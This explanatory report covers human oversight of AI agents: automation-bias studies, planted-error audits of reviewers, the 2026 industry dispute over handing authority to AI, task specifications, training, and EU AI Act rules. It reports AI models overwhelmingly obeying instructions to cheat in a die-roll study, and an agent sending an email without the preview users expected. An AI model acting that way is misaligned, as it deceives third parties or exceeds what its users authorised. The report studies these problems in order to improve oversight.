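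People who know about AI's weaknesses can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those given suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free ones.

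Human reviewers catch some errors much more easily than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. They caught 82 per cent of spelling mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. A bonus for the most accurate participants had no clear effect.

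Beck and colleagues also found that people flagged fewer errors when they had to supply the correct value themselves. An approval screen can discourage refusals in a similar way if reviewers have to explain a refusal but can approve with one click. IMDA suggests requiring reviewers to write a justification for high-risk actions whether they approve or refuse, which avoids this imbalance.

The largest effect comes from an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

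Other studies find much less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate in only 0.6 per cent of cases after seeing the AI's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong advice led participants to abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments of tissue samples, or about 7 per cent. Time pressure did not change that rate, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

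The results differ partly because the researchers divide by different totals. The 0.6 and 7 per cent figures are shares of all cases, including the many in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. Chanda and colleagues' 17 lost answers are 2.3 per cent of all 736 decisions, but 35 per cent of the decisions in which a physician was right and the AI wrong. A hospital needs the share of all cases to estimate how much harm to expect from an AI tool. But a company that relies on a reviewer as a safeguard needs to know how often the reviewer fails when the AI is wrong, and that figure is usually much higher.

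### How supervision changes with experience

As people get used to an agent, they approve fewer of its actions individually. New users of Claude Code approve every action automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's 2026 data. Users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent, according to Blockchain News. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

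The obvious explanation is that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. This could be good supervision, since a person who isn't answering constant prompts can concentrate on the result. It could also mean that users who no longer stop a bad action beforehand have to stop it halfway through, which is too late if the agent has already deleted a file or sent an email.

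The data can't show which explanation is right, because they record how often people interrupt but not how many mistakes they miss. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so some of the change may come from people adjusting the settings as they learn the product. People who have completed 750 sessions are also those who liked the agent enough to continue. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers, raises the possibility that those who watch an agent and interrupt it also read its approval requests less closely.

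### Telling a careless reviewer from a good system

IMDA advises organisations to track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions (the override rate) and how long they take to respond. It warns that a low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping, and that a short response time may indicate automation bias or fatigue. Both indicators are easy to collect, but neither measures how many errors reviewers miss.

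Consider two companies whose reviewers each handle 1,000 requests and never reject a good one.

| | Careful reviewer, good system | Careless reviewer, poor system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong requests | 10 | 90 |
| Share the reviewer catches | 90% | 10% |
| Overrides | 9 | 9 |
| Wrong requests approved | 1 | 81 |

Both companies have an override rate of 0.9 per cent, although one lets through 81 times as many errors as the other. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts, which is similarly ambiguous. Users may be clicking without reading, or the agent may mostly ask to do sensible things.

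The company can tell the two cases apart by mixing requests it knows to be wrong into the normal queue and counting how many the reviewer rejects. Of 50 planted errors, the careful reviewer would catch about 45 and the careless one about five. The company can then use the catch rate to estimate the system's error rate. If the reviewer overrode nine of the system's own requests, a 90 per cent catch rate implies about ten real errors, while a 10 per cent catch rate implies about 90.

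The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. If Beck and colleagues had planted only spelling mistakes, they would have concluded that their reviewers caught 82 per cent of errors, even though those reviewers missed most of the conceptual errors. Planted errors also have to be rare, or reviewers will be more alert than usual. If one request in 50 is planted, a reviewer who handles 120 requests an hour needs about 21 hours to see 50 planted ones. The software must also discard any planted request that the reviewer approves, so that the test itself does no harm.

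Response time is harder to interpret. Beck and colleagues' participants spent about 55 seconds on both the items they got right and those they got wrong, though time did predict accuracy once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers with the best screen were faster than those with the full log and approved fewer unsafe requests. Response time is most useful at the extreme, such as when someone approves a two-page contract in three seconds, which is too fast to have read it.

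IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. In a team where most people approve everything, the reviewer who differs may be the only one doing the job properly, so a company should compare what share of planted errors each reviewer catches before it corrects anyone.

### Decisions that some people would never delegate

In all these cases, a person approves the AI's actions because the AI might be wrong. Some people argue that certain decisions should stay with humans no matter how reliable AI becomes.

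The decision to use nuclear weapons has the widest support for being reserved for people. After Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on November 16, 2024, the US and Chinese governments both stated that the two leaders had affirmed the need for human control over that decision. The statements created no treaty and no means of checking compliance. They also left both countries free to use AI in warning systems and in the analysis that leaders receive. A president with a few minutes to decide could depend heavily on an AI's judgment that missiles are on their way. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians often gave up a correct answer when an AI presented persuasive evidence for a wrong one. Ordinary safety reasoning also supports human control, because nobody can run the millions of realistic trials needed to show that a launch system is reliable enough.

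There is less agreement about lethal force. The International Committee of the Red Cross has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. US military policy instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not necessarily require a person to approve each strike. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. His argument is based on what an enemy might do, so it would apply even if such weapons made worse decisions than soldiers.

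One reason to reserve these decisions for people is accountability. A commander who orders an unlawful attack, unlike an AI model, can stand trial. Supporters of delegation can reply that the people who built and deployed the system remain answerable, as IMDA holds. That reply holds if one of them could have foreseen the mistake. But requiring human approval doesn't guarantee accountability either, because an officer who approves 120 targets an hour will take the blame for decisions they had no real chance to make.

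Legitimacy is a stronger reason, because greater accuracy does not answer it. A court may imprison someone because the law gives it that power, and the defendant can demand reasons and appeal. A brilliant law professor might reach better verdicts than the judge, but has no right to convict anyone. By the same reasoning, an AI doesn't gain the right to pass sentence by being good at it. A legislature could grant AI that power, so the argument rules out handing over judgments by default more clearly than it rules out doing so by law. (EU law already restricts some decisions made solely by automated means.)

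The argument from dignity is that a person who may lose their life or freedom is owed a decision by someone who understands what that loss means. Critics point out that human decisions often don't meet this standard, as when a pilot bombs people they never see. The argument is also weaker when the person affected would prefer that a machine decide.

The main reply to all these arguments is that bad human decisions harm people too. According to Mills, those who favour handing over some decisions argue that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing its help becomes irrational or even unethical. They cite driverless cars. If Waymo's cars really cause far fewer injuries than human drivers, keeping people at the wheel for the sake of human control would mean more injuries to passengers and pedestrians who never agreed to the extra risk.

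This reply is strong for driving, where everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better and a company can count them. It is weaker for sentencing, where people disagree about what a just sentence is. An AI could treat similar cases more consistently than human judges do, but the sentences it gives in those cases could all be unjust.

End-of-life choices are the hardest case for those who want to reserve decisions for people, because human proxies often make mistakes. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that when patients can no longer speak for themselves, the relatives or guardians who decide for them misrepresent their wishes in about a third of cases. In the paper's own study, 15 people trained an AI agent on their values and then considered five scenarios about whether doctors should try to restart their hearts. They agreed with the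 agent's choices 86.7 per cent of the time. If both figures held in hospitals, the agent would be wrong in about 13 per cent of cases, compared with about a third for human proxies.

The two figures are not really comparable, because the participants had only just told the agent what they wanted, whereas a daughter may have to rely on a conversation from ten years ago. The participants were also healthy enough to attend a workshop, and people's wishes can change when they become ill. But six of the 15 could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them, so their alternative might be a stranger. A patient can also consent in advance to an AI proxy, whereas a defendant usually could not freely consent to an AI judge. That makes a complete ban harder to justify here than in court. Some participants suggested a compromise in which the agent decides and a person signs off.

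### The dispute over superintelligent AI

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about how much authority people should keep if AI systems far surpass human intelligence. Mills reported on November 25 that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to such systems, and in many cases should. She cited Amodei's remark in February that people will want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions than AI would.

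Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that expecting a handover is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it.

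*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimate government or people's right to govern themselves, and compared rule by AI to autocracy, which would be wrong even if efficient. In his view, Mills's article had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Axios, which published the article, stood by it.

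The two sides disagree less about governing than the argument suggests. Altman has called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", and Amodei wants AI to remain subject to democratic processes. They also all sell systems that take over more and more work. Amodei's past remarks about safety-critical cases are consistent with his reply if he meant tasks like driving, but other examples are harder to reconcile with it. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems would do a large part of what governments do, distributing resources according to what the systems decide makes sense to reward in people.

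The distinction between completing a task and governing is useful, but many public decisions involve both. An AI system that assesses a claim for disability benefits completes a task and exercises the state's power over the claimant. If an official signs each decision after 30 seconds, a person is formally in charge, but the AI makes most of the decisions. To reserve such decisions for people, a government would have to give officials enough time and information to disagree with the AI, and plant errors to check that they do so when it is wrong.

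## Training people to choose, define and check delegated tasks

A person can only correct an AI system if they know what the task is for and can recognise a bad result. Enough time and a good approval screen help, but mistakes can happen earlier, when someone picks an unsuitable task or gives careless instructions. Delegating well therefore takes skill in choosing a suitable task, specifying it and checking the result, and people can be good at one of these and poor at another. An experienced accountant may spot a wrong total immediately, yet give an agent such loose instructions that it changes the accounts instead of only reporting on them.

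### From a vague request to a specification

Suppose a manager tells an agent to "clean up the customer database". The agent could reasonably merge duplicates, correct spellings, or delete everyone who has bought nothing for two years. The manager only wanted to stop sending people the same letter twice, but the deletions could destroy records the company needs for its taxes.

A task specification is a written statement of a task's goal, limits, permissions, checks and stopping conditions. Arora and colleagues propose a format with six parts: purpose, authority, information and memory, coordination (when the agent must ask or hand over), assurance (monitoring and testing) and evolution (what happens when the model or its tools change). The authority part sorts actions into three levels: those the agent may take alone, those it may only propose until a person approves, and those it may never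 take, even if told to.

The table applies this format to the database, with invented figures.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Goal | Each customer has one record and all phone numbers have the same format, so that the next mailing reaches everyone once |
| Permitted actions | Read a copy of the customer table; reformat phone numbers in the copy; list suspected duplicates, with a reason for each |
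| Permitted after approval | Apply the new phone formats and the listed merges to the live database |
| Forbidden actions | Delete customers; change names; open payment data; contact customers; send data outside the company |
| When to ask | Two records for one customer disagree about whether the company may send marketing |
| Checks | A person reviews every pair that doesn't match on both email address and date of birth, and a random 300 of the pairs that do; the number of records falls by exactly the number of merges |
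| Stopping conditions | More than 10,000 suspected duplicates; three failed attempts at the same step; 6 p.m. on Friday |
| Data and recovery | Delete the working copy after 30 days; keep the originals of merged records for 90 days |
| Changes | Repeat a trial on 500 records if the model or the database layout changes |
| Responsible person | The head of customer records, who approves the merges and answers for the result |

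To write the specification, the manager has to settle questions that weren't obvious from the original request. For example, if one record shows that a customer refused marketing and its duplicate shows that they accepted it, somebody has to decide which record to keep, and the agent shouldn't guess.

Stopping conditions are easy to forget. Arora and colleagues point out that "keep trying" is a decision about what the system should do, and that leaving this decision out is a common cause of runaway behaviour. The limit of 10,000 helps the manager catch errors. If the agent finds far more than the expected 4,000 or so duplicates, it may be treating every family that shares an email address as one person.

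The checks save time but leave some uncertainty. Suppose 3,000 of the 4,000 pairs match on both email address and date of birth, and 1,000 don't. At 30 seconds a pair, reviewing everything would take 33 hours, while the specified checks take about 11. If all 300 sampled pairs are correct, up to about 1 per cent of the matching pairs could still be wrong, which would mean the agent had combined 30 customers' records with someone else's. The company can accept that risk because it keeps the originals for 90 days. If the reviewer finds even one wrong pair in the sample, they should check the rest before approving the merge.

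The company should also give the agent an account that cannot delete customers or open payment data, because a written specification does not block those actions. Arora and colleagues recommend more detailed specifications for riskier tasks, so not every task needs ten rows. Two lines may be enough for a routine reminder email.

### Ant International's HopSpec

The people who know a task best often don't program the agent that does it. IMDA describes how Ant International, a digital payments company, is trialling a method that lets the staff who will use an agent write and approve its steps. They do this in a HopSpec, a plain-language document that sets out what the agent should do at each step and what limits apply. Compliance officers and product managers can read and edit it too. Once the user confirms the steps, software turns them into code that runs the same way each time.

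If there is no settled procedure, the software proposes some and gives each a confidence score. In IMDA's example, a user asks whether any outgoing connections look like a reverse shell attack, in which malicious code makes a company's computer connect to an attacker. Such code can take many forms and resemble normal traffic. The software drafts a procedure that examines file names, file locations and destination addresses, and the user revises it before approval.

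Every workflow also includes checks, such as trying to reconstruct the original task from the output and having other language models cross-check the answer. If a check fails, the software notifies the user and tries again, and it stops after a set number of failures.

The main benefit is that a person can object to a bad step before it runs. But a user who couldn't have written the procedure may not notice what it leaves out, and a confidence score makes the procedure tempting to accept. Language models that check one another can also share blind spots, as the missile-interceptor experiment showed for AI-written programs. Staff approve the text, not the code, so someone still has to check that the two match. IMDA's account gives no figures on how often users catch a faulty step.

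### Instructions that make cheating easier

Vague instructions can also make it easier to ask for something dishonest. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. Nobody else saw the rolls, so participants could earn more by lying. Some of the 597 participants reported ten rolls themselves. The others instructed a machine to report for them, in one of three ways.

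| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same results. Köbis and colleagues argue that this is because writing "if the roll is 2, report 6" makes people face what they are doing, while turning a dial towards profit lets them leave the method to the machine.

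The 15 per cent figure probably makes goal-setting look worse than it is, since anyone who moved the dial one notch away from accuracy counted as partly dishonest. Most people now instruct agents in ordinary language, and when participants did that, about a quarter asked for some cheating, much as with written rules. They asked AI systems to cheat about as often as they asked people. When told to cheat fully, about half of the people given the instructions refused, even though they would earn more by complying, but the AI models overwhelmingly obeyed. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

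Managers should therefore be wary of instructions that name only a target. An agent told to "get the number of duplicates as low as possible" can do better on that target by merging the records of people who merely share a surname. Listing forbidden actions also helps. In the experiments, a strongly worded prohibition specific to the task worked best, although it usually reduced cheating without ending it.

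### What beginners already do well

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied twenty computer science students at Virginia Tech who knew chatbots well but had little experience of agents. The students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. Each did the same five tasks, which varied in privacy, stakes and reversibility. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent, how much they wanted it to ask before acting, and how much they wanted to check the result.

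| Task | Privacy risk | Stakes | Reversible | Trust | Ask first | Check result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | Low | Yes | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Moderate | No | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Recommend one of three internships | Low | Moderate | Yes | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Low | Yes | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
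| Check an assignment before submission | Moderate | High | No | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

The agent sent the email without showing a draft, and all 20 students objected, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One student had told the agent to send it but still expected it to pause first. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that the user is unhappy because the agent did something they would not have authorised, even if it did it well. A specification that separates drafting from sending would prevent this.

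The assignment check had the highest stakes, yet students were no keener to approve the agent's actions there than in the easy tasks. That makes sense, because the agent only named the file to submit and the student still decided what to submit. Students' wish to check the result didn't differ significantly between tasks either, which is harder to justify, because submitting the wrong version of an assignment does a student more harm than a clumsy schedule. Training may therefore do more good if it teaches people to check more carefully when more is at stake than if it teaches them to be cautious in general.

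The study is small, and every student did the tasks in the same order. It also can't show whether students minded that the email couldn't be undone or that another person would see it. Their strong reaction was partly to OpenClaw, which sent emails without a preview in the version tested.

### What courses and guides teach

IMDA's advice depends on how a person uses the agent. Customers mainly need information, such as what the agent may do and whom to contact when it goes wrong. Staff who build agents into their work need training as well. They should learn which uses to avoid, such as those involving confidential data, how to write instructions, and how agents commonly fail, such as by inventing facts or getting stuck in a loop after an error. IMDA also recommends refresher courses and a way for staff to report when they override an agent's action, so that the company can improve the process.

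*The AI Fluency Framework*, by professors Rick Dakan of Ringling College of Art and Design and Joseph Feller of University College Cork, offers free courses that they produced with Anthropic. The introductory course has 12 lessons and takes three to four hours. It teaches four competencies: delegation (deciding who does what), description (explaining the task to the AI), discernment (judging the output and how the AI reached it) and diligence (taking responsibility and being open about AI's role). The first three correspond closely to choosing, defining and checking tasks. But Anthropic's *AI Fluency* summarises description as covering the output, the approach and the AI's manner. It does not list permissions or stopping conditions, which matter more for an agent that takes actions than for a chatbot.

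In *Decide when Copilot or an agent is the right tool*, Microsoft concentrates on choosing tasks. It asks staff to split work into steps and judge each one by four criteria: whether it follows the same pattern each time, what happens if the output is wrong, how easily someone would notice a mistake, and how much speed matters. The answers lead to automation with human review, human-led work with AI support, or fully human-led work. Speed is a reason to automate, but Microsoft sensibly suggests that a person might keep a task that is too urgent for anyone to review.

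The guide also suggests asking Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, whether a task suits AI. That can help someone think through the criteria, but they shouldn't rely on the answer alone. Rabanser and colleagues found that some of the newest models were worse than older ones at identifying which tasks they had failed.

Wolpers (2026), who trains software teams, recommends in *The A3 Framework* that people put a task in one of three categories before they write any instructions. In Assist, the AI drafts and a person decides. In Automate, the AI does the work under set rules and a person audits it regularly. In Avoid, people don't use AI. Each category tends to fail in its own way. In Assist, people approve drafts without properly checking them, and in Automate, they stop auditing. In Avoid, they persuade themselves that a delicate email only needs an AI "starting point", which then shapes the final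 text. In Wolpers' first exercise, people list ten tasks from the past week, categorise them, and compare the categories with how they actually handled the tasks.

Even these two simple schemes differ on who should look for trends. Wolpers puts detecting trends in survey answers under Automate, with people investigating what the AI flags. Microsoft would have people lead a review of trends, with AI in support. Under either scheme, no one can classify "clean up the customer database" until they divide it into smaller tasks. Reformatting phone numbers suits automation, merging records that may be duplicates needs a person's decision, and deleting customers is best left to people.

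### Does training improve delegation?

People have plenty of room to improve at choosing which tasks to delegate to AI. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues had people and an AI system share classification tasks. Together they could outperform the AI alone when the AI decided which cases to pass to people, but not when people decided which cases to pass to the AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which reviews this research, attributes the problem to people misjudging what they know.

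It is less clear that teaching people about AI solves this. Pinski, Adam and Benlian (2023), in *AI Knowledge*, present such knowledge as a way to improve delegation. But *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people's AI literacy had no reliable effect on how much they delegated. That depended instead on how accurate they believed the AI to be. When they saw new evidence, they revised this belief in the right direction, but only about half as far as probability theory requires. For example, if good results should raise someone's estimate of the AI's accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent, it would typically rise to only about 70.

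Two experiments tested training directly. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a language model in training. They then rated their own AI literacy about 0.6 standard deviations higher than a control group of 133 did. That is a fair-sized effect, but people can feel more competent without delegating any better. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) measured something closer to performance. Sixty people ranked items by their value for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant, both before and after training in writing prompts. After the training, the assistant copied people's wrong rankings less often and gave better advice, but errors still spread through the conversations.

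Neither experiment involved handing a whole task to an agent. In the trial described earlier, a 20-hour course did not protect doctors from errors planted in ChatGPT's suggestions.

Feedback on real cases looks more promising than general lessons. *Enhancing AI Use* describes an experiment in which people were shown how certain the AI was before they decided whether to delegate, the AI's result afterwards, or both. People who saw both delegated more often and more effectively. Seeing only one had no effect on joint performance or harmed it. A company could copy this by having trainees predict whether an agent will handle a past case correctly, and then showing them what the agent did.

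Researchers don't yet seem to have run a trial that trains employees in all three skills and then counts the errors in the work they delegate. They would also need better measures than questionnaires. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes recording whether people do a task themselves, assign it to the AI, or take it back after seeing the result. Until such trials exist, a company can't treat a course certificate as proof that someone will supervise an agent well.

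### The EU's AI literacy duty

The EU has required some kind of training since February 2, 2025, when Article 4 of its AI Act took effect, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The article covers providers and deployers. An amendment changed it on July 27, 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints both versions.

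| | Original Article 4 | Since July 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What organisations must do | Take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy | Take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" |
| Level that individuals must reach | "Sufficient" | None that the organisation has to guarantee |
| Help from public bodies | Not mentioned | The Commission must publish practical examples, and the European AI Board must adopt recommendations |

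The rest of the duty is the same. It covers staff and anyone else who operates or uses AI systems on the organisation's behalf, which can include contractors. Organisations must take account of these people's knowledge and experience, the setting in which they will use the system, and the people it will affect. The definition of AI literacy still covers the skills and knowledge people need to deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks.

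The new text is a compromise. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted a purely voluntary model, while the European Parliament wanted a more prescriptive one. The text creates what lawyers call an obligation of means, which requires an organisation to make an effort but not to achieve a particular result. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

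Suppose a company gives its staff a suitable course and a fifth of them fail the final test. Under the old wording, a regulator could ask whether the company had done its best to bring its staff to a sufficient level. Under the new wording, the failed tests alone would not put the company in breach. A company that offered no training or other support would breach either version. The change is smaller than a move from compulsory to voluntary, because the original duty was already qualified by "to their best extent".

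Neither version requires organisations to test whether their staff can specify a task or catch an agent's errors. A company could satisfy Article 4 with a general course and still have reviewers who approve nearly everything.

### Losing the ability to check

Delegation can also weaken the skills people need to check the work. The immediate effect is that people look less closely, as the studies of physicians and radiologists described earlier suggest. *When the Scaffold Stays On* also cites Shaw and Nave, who found that people accepted AI suggestions with little scrutiny and felt more confident even after the AI had made mistakes. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender".

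These studies show weaker scrutiny while the AI is present, which is different from a lasting loss of skill. Detecting a lasting loss requires testing people without the AI after a long period of delegating. *When the Scaffold Stays On* follows learners through years of practice in which they could delegate, then measures how they perform in evaluations without AI. An employer could do this on a small scale by giving staff a few cases to handle without AI each quarter and comparing the results over time.

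IMDA warns that companies may lose the skills to do work they delegate to agents. For example, if an agent has handled refunds for three years and then breaks down, the company may have nobody who remembers how to do them. New staff are especially at risk of not learning such skills, because agents tend to take over the entry-level work people used to learn from. IMDA advises organisations to identify the core skills of each job and give staff enough training and real work to keep those skills.

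Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind reach a similar conclusion from what they call the paradox of automation, which they credit to a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Machines do the routine work and leave people the rare, difficult cases, but people learn to handle those cases by doing routine work. The researchers propose that a delegation system occasionally give people tasks the AI would otherwise do. For junior staff, the system would track each person's progress and choose tasks slightly beyond their current ability. The AI would provide templates at first and gradually withdraw them. Tomašev and colleagues prefer this to having junior staff watch an agent work. Experts could also write down their reasons for a judgment or list what might go wrong, which would keep them more engaged.

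Tomašev and colleagues describe the cost of returning some tasks to staff as "minor inefficiencies". In the earlier invoice example, delegating one invoice was worth $30 and cost $15.90 in checks and errors, a net gain of $14.10. If the company processes 1,000 invoices a month and returns 50 of them to staff, it gives up about $705 a month, or 5 per cent of the gain. But if ten people share those 50 invoices, each gets only five a month, which may be too few to keep anyone in practice. Tomašev and colleagues offer an argument rather than data, and don't estimate how much practice is enough.

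Having people practise without AI is harder to justify when the AI makes fewer mistakes than they do, because customers or patients bear the risk. A company can reduce that risk by having the person decide first, then compare their answer with the AI's before anything takes effect, as the dermatology physicians did in Chanda and colleagues' study. The company then pays for the work twice, and some physicians in that study gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's. But the person still gets practice, and the company can record how well they do without help.

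## How European Union law classifies tasks

A company can choose its own criteria for sorting tasks into risk tiers, but in the European Union the AI Act adds a classification that the company can't change. The Act, in force since August 2024, classifies AI systems mainly by their intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. It also applies to providers outside the EU that place a system on the EU market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

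The provider works through four questions:

1. Does the Act ban the practice (Article 5)?
2. Is the system a safety component of a regulated product, or such a product itself (Article 6(1))?
3. Does its intended purpose appear on the list of high-risk uses in Annex III (Article 6(2))?
4. If so, does an exception apply (Article 6(3))?

Most systems are neither banned nor high-risk. Few duties apply to them, though the provider of a chatbot must still make sure that users know they are dealing with AI.

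The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interprets these rules and applies them to practical examples. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published the draft for comment on May 19. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), an article by Secure Privacy, which sells privacy software, regulators will start from the guidelines, so a provider that departs from them needs a well-documented reason.

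### Banned practices

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine banned practices:

1. harmful manipulation and deception
2. harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
3. social scoring
4. assessing or predicting the risk that an individual will commit a crime (the Act bans this only when it rests solely on profiling or personality traits)
5. untargeted scraping of the internet or security-camera footage to build facial recognition databases
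6. emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
7. using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics
8. real-time remote biometric identification by law enforcement in public places
9. generating intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

The first eight bans have applied since February 2025 and the ninth since December 2, 2026. Some have exceptions. For example, an employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons.

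Small differences in design can decide whether a ban applies. The European Commission treats facial expressions and typing rhythm as biometric data, but not the words someone types. An employer that uses video to infer whether staff are bored therefore breaks the ban on emotion recognition. If it infers boredom from the wording of their emails, the ban doesn't apply, but the system may be high-risk because Annex III lists monitoring workers' behaviour. A use that is both banned and listed in Annex III remains unlawful, whatever safeguards are added.

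### Safety components of regulated products

The EU already regulates the safety of products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products or a safety component of one, and if a third party must assess whether the product meets legal requirements (a conformity assessment). One of the Commission's examples is AI used as a safety component in robot-assisted surgery.

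The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a July 2026 amendment, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A system that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that decides on which floor an empty lift should wait isn't a safety component, because its purpose is to shorten waiting times. But if a fault in it could move the lift while the doors were open, it would be a safety component, whatever the provider intended.

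The amendment also removed machinery, including factory robots, from the Act's ordinary high-risk regime. The Commission has to add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery law, and they must apply by August 2, 2028.

### The listed uses in Annex III

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Only specific uses within each area are high-risk. In employment, they include placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications, evaluating candidates, deciding on promotions and dismissals, and monitoring performance.

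A system's risk class can depend on whom it assesses and on whose behalf it is used. A system that assesses creditworthiness is high-risk if it scores individuals, but not if it scores only companies. In another of the European Commission's examples, an accounting firm uses AI to meet its legal duty to look for money laundering. The system isn't high-risk under the law enforcement heading because the firm acts on its own behalf, not for the police.

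This approach differs greatly from the company tiers described earlier. Dayos withholds security changes from its agent partly because they are hard to reverse, but an agent that made them would normally not be high-risk under the Act, because Annex III does not list ordinary IT administration. The refund agent isn't listed either, however large the payments it can make. Yet a system that ranks applicants for a two-week summer job is high-risk. A company that relied only on the legal class would leave some of its most dangerous tasks without special safeguards.

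Article 7 requires the Commission to consider how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome, and whether a person can override the system, when it decides whether to add a use to the list of high-risk uses. Providers don't weigh these factors again when they classify a product. This makes classification more predictable, since two providers that sell the same kind of CV-ranking tool should reach the same answer.

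### Four exceptions, and the rule on profiling

A system with a listed use isn't classed as high-risk if it meets one of four conditions. All four conditions rest on the idea that some systems don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The table gives examples from the European Commission's draft.

| Exception | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" |
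| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed piece of work | Replacing a person's plan with a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed decisions on benefits with earlier ones, to check quality | Checking hiring decisions while also evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics |
| Preparatory work | Giving a benefits official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide the case |

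A narrow procedural task can occur during an assessment, as long as it involves no value judgment. A system may detect that a form is incomplete so that the applicant can correct it, but it may not score the answers.

An AI system counts as improving finished work only if a person has already completed the activity and reached a result, and the system refines that result without changing anyone's rights or their legal or economic position. Rewording a refusal letter for clarity would qualify, but changing the refusal to an approval would not.

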